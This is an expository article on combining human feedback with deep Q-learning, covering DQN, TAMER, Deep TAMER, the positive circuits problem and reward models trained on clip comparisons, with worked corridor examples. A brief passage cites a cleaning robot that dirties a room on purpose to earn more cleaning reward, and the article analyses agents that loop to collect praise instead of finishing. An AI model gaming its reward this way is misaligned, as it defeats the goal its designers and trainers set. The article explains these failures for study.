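# Combining human feedback with deep Q-learning

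## What a deep Q-network learns from, and what people can add

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A neural network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced such a network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on seven Atari video games using only the screen image and changes in the game score. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

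Rewards are often delayed and infrequent. A person watching the agent can usually tell much sooner whether it is doing well, and may be able to show it what to do. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use people's demonstrations and judgements in Q-learning.

### States, actions and Q-values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state s'. These form one transition, (s, a, r, s'). The environment reward is the number that the task itself returns after each action, and it defines success. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent tries to find a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

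The Q-value Q(s,a) is the estimated discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. The best achievable values, written Q∗, obey the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a' Q∗(s',a') ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged (the E) over the environment's possible responses. An agent that knew Q∗ would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

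Q-learning turns this equation into an update rule. After a transition the algorithm computes the TD target (TD stands for temporal difference),

y = r + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

and moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards it. If s' ends the episode, no later reward exists and y is simply r. A small task needs only a table of values. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so a DQN takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value for every action. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the squared error:

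L(θ) = ( y − Q(s,a;θ) )²

The target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. This estimate lets a reward at the end of a task affect the values of earlier actions, but it also passes errors back to them.

### A five-cell corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0, where a left move leaves it in place. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

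Working backwards from the goal gives the best values. Moving right from cell 3 earns 1 immediately. Moving right from cell 2 earns nothing but leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Each further step back multiplies the value by 0.9, giving 0.81 for cell 1 and 0.729 for cell 0. Moving left is worth less because the agent then has to walk back.

| Cell | Value of moving right | Value of moving left |
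|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

Right has the highest value in every cell, but the margin shrinks from 0.19 in cell 3 to 0.073 in cell 0, so an error of 0.1 in one estimate can reverse the order in cell 0 but not in cell 3.

An agent whose estimates all start at zero has no reason to prefer either direction. If it moves at random, it needs 20 steps on average to reach cell 4 for the first time. A corridor n moves long takes n(n + 1) steps on average, or 10,100 for a hundred moves. Random movement does far worse when any wrong move ends the episode, as in the chain of states that Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) built in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. It reaches the reward at the end of an n-move chain with probability 2^−n, which is 1 in 16 for four moves and less than one in a million for twenty.

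The agent also has to reach the reward several times before its estimates for the earlier cells reflect it. Suppose it walks straight from cell 0 to cell 4 several times, updating after each move with α = 1, so that each update sets the estimate equal to its target. The first walk changes only the value of moving right from cell 3, because when the agent passed through the earlier cells, the cell ahead still had a value of zero. The second walk sets the value for cell 2 to 0.9, the third sets cell 1 to 0.81, and the fourth sets cell 0 to 0.729. With α = 0.5, the estimate for cell 0 after four walks is 0.046, a sixteenth of the true value.

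Value reaches earlier states sooner when the target includes rewards from more steps. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) train a Q-network partly on recorded human play, and some of their targets add up ten steps of reward before using an estimate for the rest. In the corridor, a four-step target would give cell 0 its full value after one successful walk.

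### Replay, target networks and double Q-learning

A DQN stores transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them instead of taking them in the order they occur. Mnih and colleagues chose this design for three reasons: each transition can be used in many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and mixing old and new behaviour weakens the feedback loop in which the current policy determines its own training data. In the usual Atari set-up, the buffer holds the last million transitions, and each one is drawn about eight times.

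The order of replay affects how fast value spreads. If a buffer holds only the four rightward moves of the corridor, again with α = 1, replaying them from last to first sets all four values in four updates. Random draws need 16 updates on average, because at any moment only one of the four moves can carry the value back another cell. Schaul and colleagues replayed a transition more often when its TD error, the gap between target and estimate, was large, and this beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. But they also found that noise in the rewards produces large errors. A mistaken human score, stored as a reward, could therefore be replayed more often than a correct one.

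The target network deals with a different problem. Since y depends on the network's own weights, every update shifts the target as well. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe the standard remedy, a second copy of the network with weights θ⁻, which supplies the targets. The algorithm copies the main network's weights into it at intervals and otherwise holds it fixed:

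y = r + γ max_a' Q(s',a';θ⁻)

This steadies learning but slows the spread of reward. If every move has its own table entry, value in the corridor can travel back only one cell per refresh, so it cannot reach cell 0 until three refreshes after the agent has learned the value of the final move. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) refreshes the copy every 7,500 updates on Atari.

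Double Q-learning corrects a bias that comes from the max. Estimates contain errors, and the highest estimate is likely to be one that errs upwards. Suppose that all m actions in a state have the same true value and that the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the maximum then overshoots by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average: a third for two actions, 0.89 for the eighteen that some Atari games allow. Their Double DQN chooses the next action with the main network and values it with the target network:

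y = r + γ Q(s', argmax_a' Q(s',a';θ); θ⁻)

Double DQN only partly corrects the overestimation, because its target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two Q-functions, using each to estimate the value of the action the other selected. Their method reduced the overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) later stabilised Q-learning without a large replay buffer or a target network, by normalising the Q-network's layers and running many copies of the environment in parallel. The buffer is still useful for human feedback, though, because it can hold a person's transitions beside the agent's own. Q-learning can use both because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of acting well from transitions that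 another policy produced, whether by moving at random or by following a person's choices. But Gallici and colleagues identify off-policy data as a main source of instability, since the data may come from a very different mix of situations than the learned policy would meet.

### What people can supply

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. One walk along the corridor yields four state-action pairs, plus the final reward if the recording includes it. Demonstrating is demanding, because the person must be able to do the task and work the agent's controls. The recording provides a good action for every state on the path, but no information about states the person never entered.

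A critique is a judgement of a particular action in a particular state, such as "left was wrong in cell 2". The person has to single out the moment, but the agent then learns exactly which decision was wrong. A critique may come with a correction, or with a mark on the part of the scene that mattered. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a correction takes further thought, because the person must imagine events that did not happen.

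Scores are easier to give than demonstrations because the evaluator only needs to judge the task, not perform it. The evaluator watches the agent and presses a button for +1 or −1. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), cites an agent trained on scores that outperformed its trainers. But a score doesn't show which of the last few actions the person had in mind, and when there are more than two possible actions, a −1 doesn't show which one would have been better.

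In a comparison, a person says which of two short clips of behaviour is better. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of answers needed can be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent takes. Each answer carries little information. If a person prefers the path 1→2→3 to the path 1→0→1, their answer doesn't show which step made the difference or how much better the preferred path is.

Few studies measure how much effort teaching takes from the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares people who answered preference queries about a robot with an earlier group who guided the robot by hand, with twelve people in each group. Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and there was no evidence that the queries raised mental workload. Much of that gap probably comes from moving a robot arm, so demonstrating a video game with a controller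 should be less physically demanding.

Which kind of feedback teaches the agent most depends on the number of queries. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, examined how far each kind narrows down the set of reward functions the person might have in mind. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the set most, because a single demonstration ranks the person's path above every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. The analysis assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes, but even then comparisons could do badly. In a grid with lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, and the agent learned more from an emergency-stop button.

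No single kind of feedback works best on every task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Judgements about groups of similar states generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a simulated swimming task. Because programs generated all of the feedback, the ranking doesn't account for the effort real people would have to make or most of the mistakes they would make.

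### Poor but correct, rich but flawed

Human reward here means a number that reflects a person's judgement of the agent's behaviour and is used to train the agent. When the task already supplies a reward, the designer has two signals with opposite strengths. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) calls environment reward "poor yet flawless" and human reward "informationally rich yet flawed".

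In chess, for example, the environment returns 0 for every move until the game ends, so a move that loses the queen gets the same reward as one that captures the opponent's. A person who understands the game can judge a move within seconds because their judgement already accounts for its long-term consequences. But people make mistakes, get bored and often settle for low standards. Environment reward cannot be wrong in this way because, together with the rules of the environment, it determines which behaviour is best.

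Earlier experiments by the same researchers fit this contrast. Using a method called TAMER, they trained agents only on scores that people gave them, in Tetris and in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. These agents were well ahead of ordinary reinforcement learners in the early episodes, but many of the reinforcement learners overtook them with more training.

Environment reward is flawless only for the task as somebody coded it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room on purpose to earn more reward for cleaning it. When the coded reward doesn't match what its designers wanted, human judgement may be the better guide, and it would be a mistake to treat environment reward as the final authority.

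### Where a human signal can enter

A designer must also decide which part of the learner the human signal should change. There are four places to put it:

- The reward. The agent trains on r' = r + βh, where h is the human reward and β its weight, or on h alone. The TD target then carries h back to earlier states just as it carries r, along with any mistakes in it.
- The choice of action. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), where the feedback model Ĥ predicts the score a person would give. The updates leave Ĥ out. The human signal therefore changes which transitions the agent collects, while the Q-values go on estimating environment reward.
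- The loss. A second term joins the squared error, for example a penalty whenever an action that the person rejected has a higher Q-value than one the person approved. This acts at once on the states in question, without waiting for a reward to travel back.
- The replay buffer. The person's transitions go into the store beside the agent's. In the corridor, one demonstration puts the rewarding move into the buffer before the agent has taken a step. That saves the random search, though the value still has to spread back from cell to cell.

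Poole and Lee sort the methods differently, by whether they alter the reward, the value function or the policy. In a DQN the value function is the network itself, so only training can make a lasting change to it, and the direct ways to influence training are through the loss and the buffer. A method can also intervene in more than one place, as Hester and colleagues do by keeping demonstrations in the buffer and adding a term for them to the loss.

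Whether human feedback helps can depend on where it enters the learning algorithm. Knox and Stone took feedback models already trained on people's scores and combined them with a single reinforcement learner in eight ways. In Mountain Car, several of the combinations beat the learner on its own. Giving the learner the model's prediction as an extra input consistently did worse than using no human feedback. Their learner was SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning, with a linear function instead of a deep network, so the ranking may not carry over to a DQN. Designers of agents that operate computers also have to choose where feedback enters when a learned evaluator, rather than a person, judges the agent's work.

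## Replacing environment reward with a person's live scores

The most direct way to use a person's scores is to train on them alone and ignore the environment's reward. People can then teach a task that has no reward function, or teach a familiar task the way they prefer.

Before training starts, the designer has to decide what a score means. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right from cell 2 and the person presses +1. The designer can treat this as a reward like any other, an amount earned at that moment, to which the agent should add everything it expects to earn later. With h for the score, the TD target is then

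y = h + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

The designer can instead treat the score as a judgment of the step that already accounts for the future. The person pressed the key because they know the goal lies to the right. Adding later scores would count the future twice, so the target is the score itself, y = h.

In code, the choice only changes γ, since setting it to 0 removes everything after h. But the same scores can produce opposite behaviour depending on its value.

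### TAMER: predict the score and act on it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the score as a verdict on what the agent has just done. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), relies on the trainer responding within seconds, as in the chess example, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves earned the score. The score can then serve as a label, and learning to predict labels from examples is ordinary supervised learning, which is a much easier problem.

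The agent fits a feedback model, Ĥ(s,a), to the person's scores. If the person has given a score since the last time step, the agent compares it with the model's prediction for the previous state and action, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If the person has given no score, the agent skips the update, because silence may only mean that the person has looked away or is satisfied and has stopped scoring. In either case, the agent then observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted score.

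The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. The agent also doesn't need random moves to explore, at least in the tasks that Knox and Stone tried. A trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted score falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

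In the corridor, the person gives +1 for each step right and nothing for a step left. All predictions start at zero, and each update sets the prediction equal to the score. The agent chooses at random in each cell until it has stepped right from there once, after which it always steps right from that cell. It reaches cell 4 in 11 steps on average, compared with 20 for random movement. In a corridor a hundred moves long, the averages are 299 and 10,100. The agent's second walk goes straight to the goal because value doesn't have to propagate back from the end.

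Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program, and none of the trainers knew how the agents learned. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing 66 lines on average. The ordinary reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best Tetris programs of the time showed no improvement in their first hundred games, but they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agents ever did. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better.

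### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

Now suppose a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.9 receives the same scores in the corridor and treats them as rewards. In cell 3, a step right earns 1 and ends the episode, so finishing is worth 1. A step left earns nothing, but from cell 2 the agent can step right again for another +1, then left, and so on for ever. Shuttling between the two cells is worth

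0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of scores therefore walks to cell 3, turns round and never reaches the goal. Longer training doesn't help, because moving back and forth is the best policy for these rewards.

Looping is worth more to the agent than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618. The trainer could prevent this with a larger score at the goal, but that score would have to exceed 4.74 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. Punishing steps to the left is more practical. If each one scores −1, shuttling at γ = 0.9 is worth (−1 + 0.9)/0.19 = −0.53 and the agent finishes. A score of −0.5 isn't enough, because shuttling is then worth 2.1.

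Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It matters mainly because people praise more readily than they punish. In a longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone added up the scores that 46 people gave TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

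To test how this bias affects a far-sighted agent, Knox and Stone had a reinforcement learner maximise the reward predicted by each of 19 Mountain Car trainers' feedback models at a range of discount factors. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. For almost every trainer, the failing agents collected more predicted human reward than the agents that climbed the hill. However, the trainers had taught agents that acted on immediate scores, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently.

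A further experiment addressed this objection by letting people train the far-sighted agents directly. Forty-two people recruited online taught an agent to cross a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person's agent used one of five discount factors (γ), from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. With seven to ten people per group, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant.

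The trainers adapted. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Yet 35 of the 42 feedback models still contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from people who had mostly punished. To avoid every such loop, a trainer would have to track the total of their scores along every route that returns to its starting point, which few people would do unprompted.

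### What people mean by a score

These experiments compare how well agents learn under each reading, but they don't directly show what trainers intend. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* investigates this with a virtual animal-training task in which the two readings predict different feedback. In two experiments, one with isolated actions and one with a learner that changed over time, people's feedback looked more like comments on actions than like rewards for a learner to maximise. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion.

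A person's feedback may indicate how good an action is in absolute terms, as TAMER assumes, or how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour, as an algorithm called COACH assumes. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the interpretation the algorithm assumed.

### Looking further ahead without the loop

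When an agent acts on immediate scores, its feedback model records which action the trainer likes in each state, but not where those actions lead. If a wall blocks the usual route, the agent has no goal to plan towards, so the trainer has to teach the detour step by step.

Knox and Stone found a way to keep a high discount factor in their maze. When the agent reached the goal, they sent it back to the start instead of ending the episode, and they let later rewards count towards earlier moves. In the corridor, an agent that always moves right would then earn +1 at every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Turning back once in cell 3 would be worth 9. Finishing becomes the better choice because it no longer stops the praise.

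With this change, 107 new trainers did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. The far-sighted agents also learned something about the goal. Of the 19 agents trained successfully at γ = 0.99, 18 found the goal from each of ten cells off the usual route, and 9 reached it after an obstacle blocked that route. No agent trained with γ below 0.9 got around the obstacle.

A DQN seems unlikely to benefit in the same way. The successful agents had a complete map of the maze and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on cells near the agent, the agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70. They suspect the cause was again that most scores were positive. Cells the agent had visited acquired positive values while unvisited cells stayed at zero, so the agent kept returning to cells it had already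 visited. Q-learning also concentrates its updates on states near those the agent visits. For practical applications, Knox and Stone recommend acting on immediate scores.

Making every score negative would also remove the loops, but the agent would then try to end the episode as quickly as possible, whether the ending was good or bad. If the corridor had a pit beside the start, an agent that lost a point with every step would enter the pit to end the episode.

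### Deep TAMER: from screen images to predicted scores

The early TAMER agents used linear models with features that suited the task. A game screen calls for a deep network, which normally needs far more examples than one person can provide in a sitting. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, dealt with this by training most of the network before the person arrived and reusing each score many times. Their system works as follows:

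1. Before any scoring, the agent plays at random in a simulator while an autoencoder learns from the screens. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that rebuilds it. The input is the two latest screens, each 160 by 160 pixels in greyscale, or 51,200 numbers in all. The encoder reduces them to 100. Its 76,035 weights then stay fixed, and the decoder plays no further part.
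2. A small network with 16 units per layer takes those 100 numbers and outputs one predicted score for each available action. It has fewer than 2,000 weights, and these are all that the person's scores have to train.
3. At each time step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.
4. When the person gives a score, the program identifies the recent frames that it might refer to. It stores them with the score in a feedback replay buffer, which keeps every score until the session ends.
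5. The network learns at two moments. Each new score triggers an update at once, so that the trainer sees the agent respond. In addition, every ten time steps the network trains on a random batch of earlier scores.

People gave a score about once every 25 time steps, so a hundred steps brought about four immediate updates and ten from the buffer. The error for each example is

ℓ = w ( Ĥ(s,a) − h )²

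and it changes only the output for the action the agent actually took. The weight w expresses how likely it is that the person was judging that particular frame.

### Which frame did the person mean?

The game runs at about 20 frames a second, so by the time a person has seen something, judged it and pressed a key, dozens of frames may have passed. Deep TAMER assumes a probability distribution f for the delay. If a frame was on screen from time t_s to t_e and the score arrived at t_f, its weight is the probability that the delay falls in the matching interval:

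w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s

Warnell and colleagues use a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 4 seconds for the delay between a frame and its score. A score that arrives ten seconds into the session can therefore refer to any frame shown between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds. Each frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so 76 frames share the score, each with a weight of 0.05/3.8 = 0.013. A frame shown at 9.9 seconds gets a weight of zero because nobody could have reacted to it in time.

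Most of those 76 frames had little to do with the person's judgement, but the agent can still find the ones that mattered by averaging over many scores. If the model had a separate entry for every state and action, the best prediction for each would be the weighted average of all the scores applied to it. The agent stands still before both good and bad throws, so the average for standing still might be near zero. Releasing the ball from a good position might be followed by nine scores of +1 and one of −1, for an average of 0.8.

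The original TAMER fitted the weighted sum of its predictions over the whole window to the score. If two frames each have a weight of 0.5 and the score is 1, predictions of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1. Deep TAMER's loss pulls each prediction towards 1 separately. Warnell and colleagues suspected that this better reflected how people use scores, but they didn't compare the two losses on the same network.

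### A network that looks like a DQN

Deep TAMER has the outward form of a DQN, with one output per action and a replay buffer, but the numbers mean different things.

| | DQN | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an action | Discounted sum of future environment rewards | Score a person would give the action |
| Training target | r + γ max_a' Q(s',a';θ⁻) | h |
| Contents of the buffer | Recent transitions, whether or not they brought reward | Every score, with the frames it may refer to |
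| Main purpose of the buffer | Reusing data and steadying learning | Getting more updates from few scores |
| Exploration | Occasional random actions | None beyond the trainer's corrections |

Deep TAMER needs no target network because the person's score h doesn't depend on the network's weights. Its targets also contain no max that could inflate them. A mistaken score does less damage too, because it affects only the frames in its window and others that look like them.

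In the corridor, a fully trained Ĥ gives moving right a value of 1 in every cell. The corresponding Q-values rise from 0.729 in cell 0 to 1 in cell 3. The two agents would behave identically, but adding Ĥ to a Q-value requires choosing a weight that makes the two scales comparable.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, which the deep reinforcement learners of the time played poorly. Several scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

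Nine people took part. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes, giving it roughly 1,000 scores. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average game score passed their trainers' average. By the end, it had also passed the scores of a professional game tester and an earlier method by Hester and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations and had held the best result on Bowling. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them.

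Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their agents learned nothing useful in fifteen minutes. This was probably because a linear model is too simple to learn from raw pixels, although the two systems also differed in their loss functions and use of replay. Double DQN also failed in that time, as expected.

Some of these comparisons unfairly favor Deep TAMER. The fifteen minutes exclude the random play used to train the encoder, and two games are hardly enough to show how well a newcomer can bowl. But the reinforcement learners still played badly after at least 50 million training steps, while a Deep TAMER session lasted about 18,000 frames. Deep TAMER's advantages in these comparisons are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

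Bowling also suits this kind of teaching because it is hard to play well but easy to judge, since anyone can see how many pins have fallen. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, and gave their scores two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. They were therefore mostly reporting a result rather than predicting one. In a task where a good move takes minutes to show its benefit, trainers would have to predict its consequences, and the Bowling results provide little evidence of how well people can do that.

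The wait for the pins also explains why the choice of delay distribution mattered. Eight more people trained agents with a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds, and these agents did worse. The decisive actions took place two to four seconds before the score, a range that receives 53% of the weight under the uniform distribution but only about 0.6% under the gamma distribution. The gamma distribution therefore gave nearly all the credit to the last two seconds, when the player usually had nothing left to do. A distribution that fits human reaction times can thus credit the wrong actions in a task where people wait to see what happens before scoring.

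Warnell and colleagues tried no other settings, because each would have required more hours of human training. They tested only Bowling, and later Q-learners may no longer need a person's help with that game. The agent also did not use the game's score, which was available throughout and could have helped it keep improving after the trainer left.

### Later tests of live scoring

Deep TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted score, which works only when the possible actions can be listed. *CREW* (2024) extends it to continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, by training a second network to find actions with high predicted scores. Fifty people each spent thirty minutes guiding these agents.

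*GUIDE* (2024) uses live scores as a dense reward, an interpretation that TAMER rejected. Its experiments also involved 50 people, who gave ten minutes of feedback on three games, including Bowling, and its comparisons included the continuous version of Deep TAMER. After the person stops, a model trained on their scores supplies the reward for another ten minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) credits this use of scores with superior performance on difficult visual tasks, so the danger of loops does not rule it out everywhere. But *Pref-GUIDE* also identifies a weakness in training a model to predict the scores directly. A person's standards shift during a session, so the same behaviour may earn a different score later. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore converts the scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour that occurred close together, when the person was probably still applying the same standard.

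## Replacing environment reward with a model trained on comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* derives its comparisons from scores, but people can also compare clips directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict a reward r̂ for every step so that the rewards would account for people's answers, and then trained the agent on the predicted rewards.

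A TAMER agent simply takes the action with the highest predicted score. Here the agent adds up predicted rewards over time, as it would add up rewards from the environment:

y = r̂ + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

### Why ask for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. A comparison depends only on the two clips on the screen, so a shift in the person's standards during a session matters less.

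Training on comparisons also means the network doesn't have to predict numbers that vary widely in size. In simulated robot tasks, a model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on each clip's total reward. In Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their signs, neither kind of training was consistently better.

The model learned more from clips than from single frames. People need a moment to understand any scene, so judging a short clip takes them only slightly longer than judging a still image. Most answers took three to five seconds.

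A deep reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could score. A reward model trained on a small sample of human judgements can supply rewards for all of it. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to demonstrate or to describe in a reward function. Better interfaces may further reduce the human effort required. In an expert evaluation, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) obtained 86.7% more preferences by presenting clips in groups instead of pairs.

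### From answers to rewards

Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison, converts these totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 give the same result.

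Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers:

loss = −μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) − μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)

The weights (μ₁, μ₂) are (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) if they found the clips equally good. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training raises the predicted total for the preferred clip and lowers it for the other, with larger changes when the model had given the person's choice a lower probability.

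People sometimes press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious. If the totals differ by 10, one such mistake adds 10 to the loss and can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and reduces the loss from that mistake to 3.

Comparisons between clips don't determine the zero point of the reward. The clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. But if episodes end, the constant can make the agent postpone or hurry the ending. Christiano and colleagues hid the endings from the agent, so that each game became one continuous episode. With a discount factor γ, a constant c then adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

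### A Q-network trained on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. They expected these methods to cope better with a reward that changes during training. A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues showed that a DQN-based agent could also learn from comparisons. They started from the demonstration-trained Q-learner of Hester and colleagues and tested their agent on nine Atari games, hiding the game's reward from it and covering the on-screen score with a black patch.

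Training went as follows:

1. The agent trained on an expert game tester's recordings for 20,000 batches. A large-margin loss pushed the Q-value of each action the expert took above the values of the alternatives.
2. The agent played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips drawn at random from its play. Each clip was 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trained on these answers for 50,000 batches. It received the four latest frames as input, but not the agent's action.
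4. The agent trained on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, this time with meaningful predicted rewards for the recorded steps.
5. The agent played 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed. The annotator then compared clips from the new play, and the reward model trained for 6,250 batches. This cycle ran 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Labelling slowed as training went on, from roughly 50 pairs per cycle to about 5. Even the full schedule covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

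In some runs, the program also created labels by pairing early clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration clip as better. This added up to 1,000 labels without any work by the annotator.

### Why old Q-values become stale

Whenever the reward model changes, rewards calculated earlier go out of date. The replay buffer held a million of the agent's transitions, enough for ten cycles, so stored rewards would have come from up to ten versions of the model. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored the transitions without rewards and calculated the rewards each time they drew a batch. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves the same problem for a DQN by relabelling the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes.

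Updated rewards correct only part of the TD target. The rest, γ max_a' Q(s',a'), comes from a network that learned from earlier rewards. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for reaching cell 4 of the corridor, and the agent has learned the correct values for that reward. New answers then lower the prediction to 0.5. The target for moving right from cell 3 falls to 0.5 immediately, but the target for moving right from cell 2 stays at 0.9 until the estimate for cell 3 comes down. The correction has to spread back from cell to cell, as the original value did.

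The target network slows this process. Ibarz and colleagues refreshed theirs every 8,000 steps, about twelve times per cycle, and used targets containing one or three steps of reward. With a separate table entry for each state, a change in reward could travel back only about 40 steps, or less than three seconds of play, before the reward model changed again. A deep network can spread changes faster because similar screens share weights.

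Prioritised replay is also slow to respond to changes in reward. A transition's priority depends on its TD error when the program last sampled it, so a transition whose reward has just changed keeps its old priority until the program samples it again.

*Pref-GUIDE* also warns that training can become unstable when the policy and the reward model change together. The DQN still learned despite these problems. Without demonstrations, it scored 1,600 in Enduro and 100 in Breakout, compared with 0 and 20 for the earlier policy-gradient agent. The policy-gradient agent scored higher in Beamrider (10,000 to 3,000) and Q*bert (13,000 to 5,800).

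### Why the scale of the reward matters

The scale of a learned reward is a poor measure of how much each outcome is worth. If the model doubles two clips' total rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred rises from 0.73 to 0.88, but the ranking stays the same. Training on very consistent answers can therefore produce larger rewards even when the differences between clips are unimportant.

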